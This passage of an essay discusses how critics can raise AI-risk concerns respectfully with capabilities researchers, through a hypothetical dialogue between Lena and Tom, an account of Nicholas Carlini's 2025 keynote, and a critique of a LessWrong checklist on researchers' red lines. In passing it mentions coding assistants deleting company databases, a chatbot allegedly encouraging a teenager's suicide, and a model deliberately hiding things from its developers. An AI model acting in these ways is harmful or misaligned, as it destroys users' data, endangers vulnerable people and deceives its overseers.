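A critic can raise the concern respectfully by stating it openly, so that the researcher doesn't have to guess, and by saying how sure they are of each part. Suppose Lena disagrees with a capabilities researcher about whether the work is harmful. She tells the researcher that she thinks there is maybe a one in ten chance we lose control of AI, and that two months matters because the people trying to prevent that need the time. She adds that the one in ten is a rough estimate and that she is surer about the time. When the researcher replies, "So I'm killing people," Lena says, "I think the work's dangerous. It does bother me that you do it. I also wanted to have dinner with you."

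The conversation is most likely to go wrong here. Tom has heard a harsher judgement than the one Lena made, much as the meat-eaters did. If she had rushed to say she was sure his work was fine, she would have taken back the one point she came to make. Answering "well, statistically" would have ended the conversation. Many people in Tom's place would change the subject on hearing "one in ten", and Lena would have to let them.

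Someone raising the concern can be honest about what they want, ask for something smaller, and accept a refusal. For example, if a researcher asks, "Do you want me to quit?", they might say yes, but ask only that he talk to the evaluations team about transferring before the next big training run. He may refuse because the team isn't hiring at his level and he likes his current work and is good at it. They can accept that without arguing and still ask where he thinks they're wrong.

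Lena tells Tom both what she would like and what she is asking for, so he won't discover later that the small request was the start of a campaign. The request is specific enough for Tom to refuse, and he does. She could have spoiled the conversation by pointing out that "I like this" isn't much of an argument, when he wasn't offering it as one.

Raising the concern respectfully includes saying what evidence would change your mind and asking the researcher what would change theirs. Suppose Lena tells Tom, a capabilities researcher, that his work makes things worse because safety researchers need more time. Tom replies that they had all of last year, and that half of what they found came from being given a better model to study. Lena says that if most of the useful results really needed a newer model, she would have to drop her claim that he is making things worse. She doesn't think they did,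 but she admits she hasn't counted and accepts his offer to send a list. She then asks what would make him stop. Tom says he would stop if a model deliberately hid something from its developers in a real run, not in a rigged test, and he agrees to write that down and send it with the list.

Tom has found the assumption that Lena's case depends on, which is that safety researchers would use extra time well. Lena has said what would change her mind about it. She then has to read the list properly, because if she only skims it for mistakes, she was pretending when she invited a counter-argument.

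Tom's condition is weaker than it sounds, because someone who wants to keep a job can usually find a reason why the test was rigged. He may never send the email. Lena could ask him next time what would count as a real run. Tom hasn't promised to quit, so she shouldn't tell their other friends that he has.

### Nicholas Carlini at a conference on language models

In October 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, gave a keynote to people who build and study language models. He began the written version, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), by saying that he works for a company that trains these models, that he wouldn't if he thought they were "definitely net negative", and that he stands to gain financially if they succeed. He told readers to bear this in mind.

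He made fun of his own research before questioning anyone else's. He had spent most of a decade on attacks that trick image classifiers. In a famous example, tiny changes to a picture's pixels make a program mistake a cat for guacamole. He asked whether anybody cared about that, and admitted that he didn't.

Carlini went through harms roughly from the most certain to the most speculative. The early ones included data centres raising electricity prices for their neighbours and coding assistants deleting company databases. He spent longest on a 16-year-old boy whose parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. He left mass surveillance, bioweapons and human extinction until later. He mostly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he told the audience to work out their own objections to it instead of calling it science fiction. If Kalla and Broockman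 are right about stories, the boy's story may have affected listeners more than the other examples did.

A conference speaker can't ask everyone in the audience what they work on, so Carlini looked through the papers. About 80% were about improving language models. Around 20% related to safety if he counted generously, and 10% if he didn't, much the same as the year before. He said his goal was to get people who make models more capable to work on safety instead, and he hoped for a much larger share of safety papers the following year. For homework, he asked listeners what they would do differently. He had already shifted about half of his own time to risks he once considered science fiction.

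This is a vaguer request than Lena's. Anyone could satisfy it by thinking for a few minutes, or by adding the word "safety" to an existing project, as some of the academics Hobbhahn met had done. But Carlini had reason not to be specific, because he didn't know what most of the audience were good at. He thinks people aren't interchangeable, and said he himself didn't know how to do useful research on AI systems that pursue harmful aims.

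Carlini was blunter than Lena about responsibility. After an earlier talk, a cryptographer had asked why he should work on AI safety when his field hadn't caused the problem, and Carlini admitted he had no great answer. He told the language-model researchers that they had no such excuse: "You made the problem, it's your job to fix it." This comes close to blaming them, though he softened it by saying "we" in much of the talk. He said he didn't want to be remembered like the scientists who improved cigarettes in the 1950s, and hoped his listeners didn't want that either.

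Carlini believes he would quit his job at Anthropic if he thought the models did more harm than good, but he ends by saying that he doesn't know whether they do. He recommends writing down in advance what you would do if a given thing happened. For example, he might support releasing models openly as long as they can't easily help someone make something as destructive as a nuclear weapon. But he names no event that would make him quit, and the listeners he asked to rethink their careers could reasonably have asked him for one.

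### Six questions on LessWrong

In 2026 a psychologist and an AI researcher posted a checklist on LessWrong for AI researchers to go through by themselves. It asks whether they:

1. have red lines, meaning acts by their employer that would make them quit or take some other costly step
2. have written these down and shared them
3. have resisted "moral disengagement", the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their conscience
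4. keep track of what their employer is really doing
5. object inside the company
6. object in public.

The third question is a problem because the post lists under it the usual defences of working at an AI lab, such as helping from the inside or choosing a more careful company, as kinds of moral disengagement. Some people do use them that way. But a researcher who has thought it through and honestly believes that a careful company does more good than harm will say the same words as one who is making excuses, and the checklist doesn't help anyone tell them apart. If a critic treats every defence as moral disengagement, the researcher has no way to answer. The post also brings up a chemist whom the Allies executed for supplying poison gas to Auschwitz, the kind of comparison that had made Boaz Barak want to avoid his critics.

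The post recommends saying "company" instead of "lab", and "AI system" instead of "AI model", because the usual words sound harmless. One reader, who doesn't do capabilities research, found it obnoxious to tell people to adopt words that assume the writer's worldview, and thought any capabilities researcher would be annoyed. Another reader defended the post as advice for people who already accept the danger and don't want to pick up their employer's way of talking. A moderator warned that parts of the post were unmarked AI-generated text, which probably made it less persuasive to AI researchers.

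The first two questions are still worth asking despite these objections. They are close to what Lena asked Tom, but the post's version is better because it has people write down what they will do as well as what would make them do it. A researcher can answer them without first agreeing that the job is harmful.
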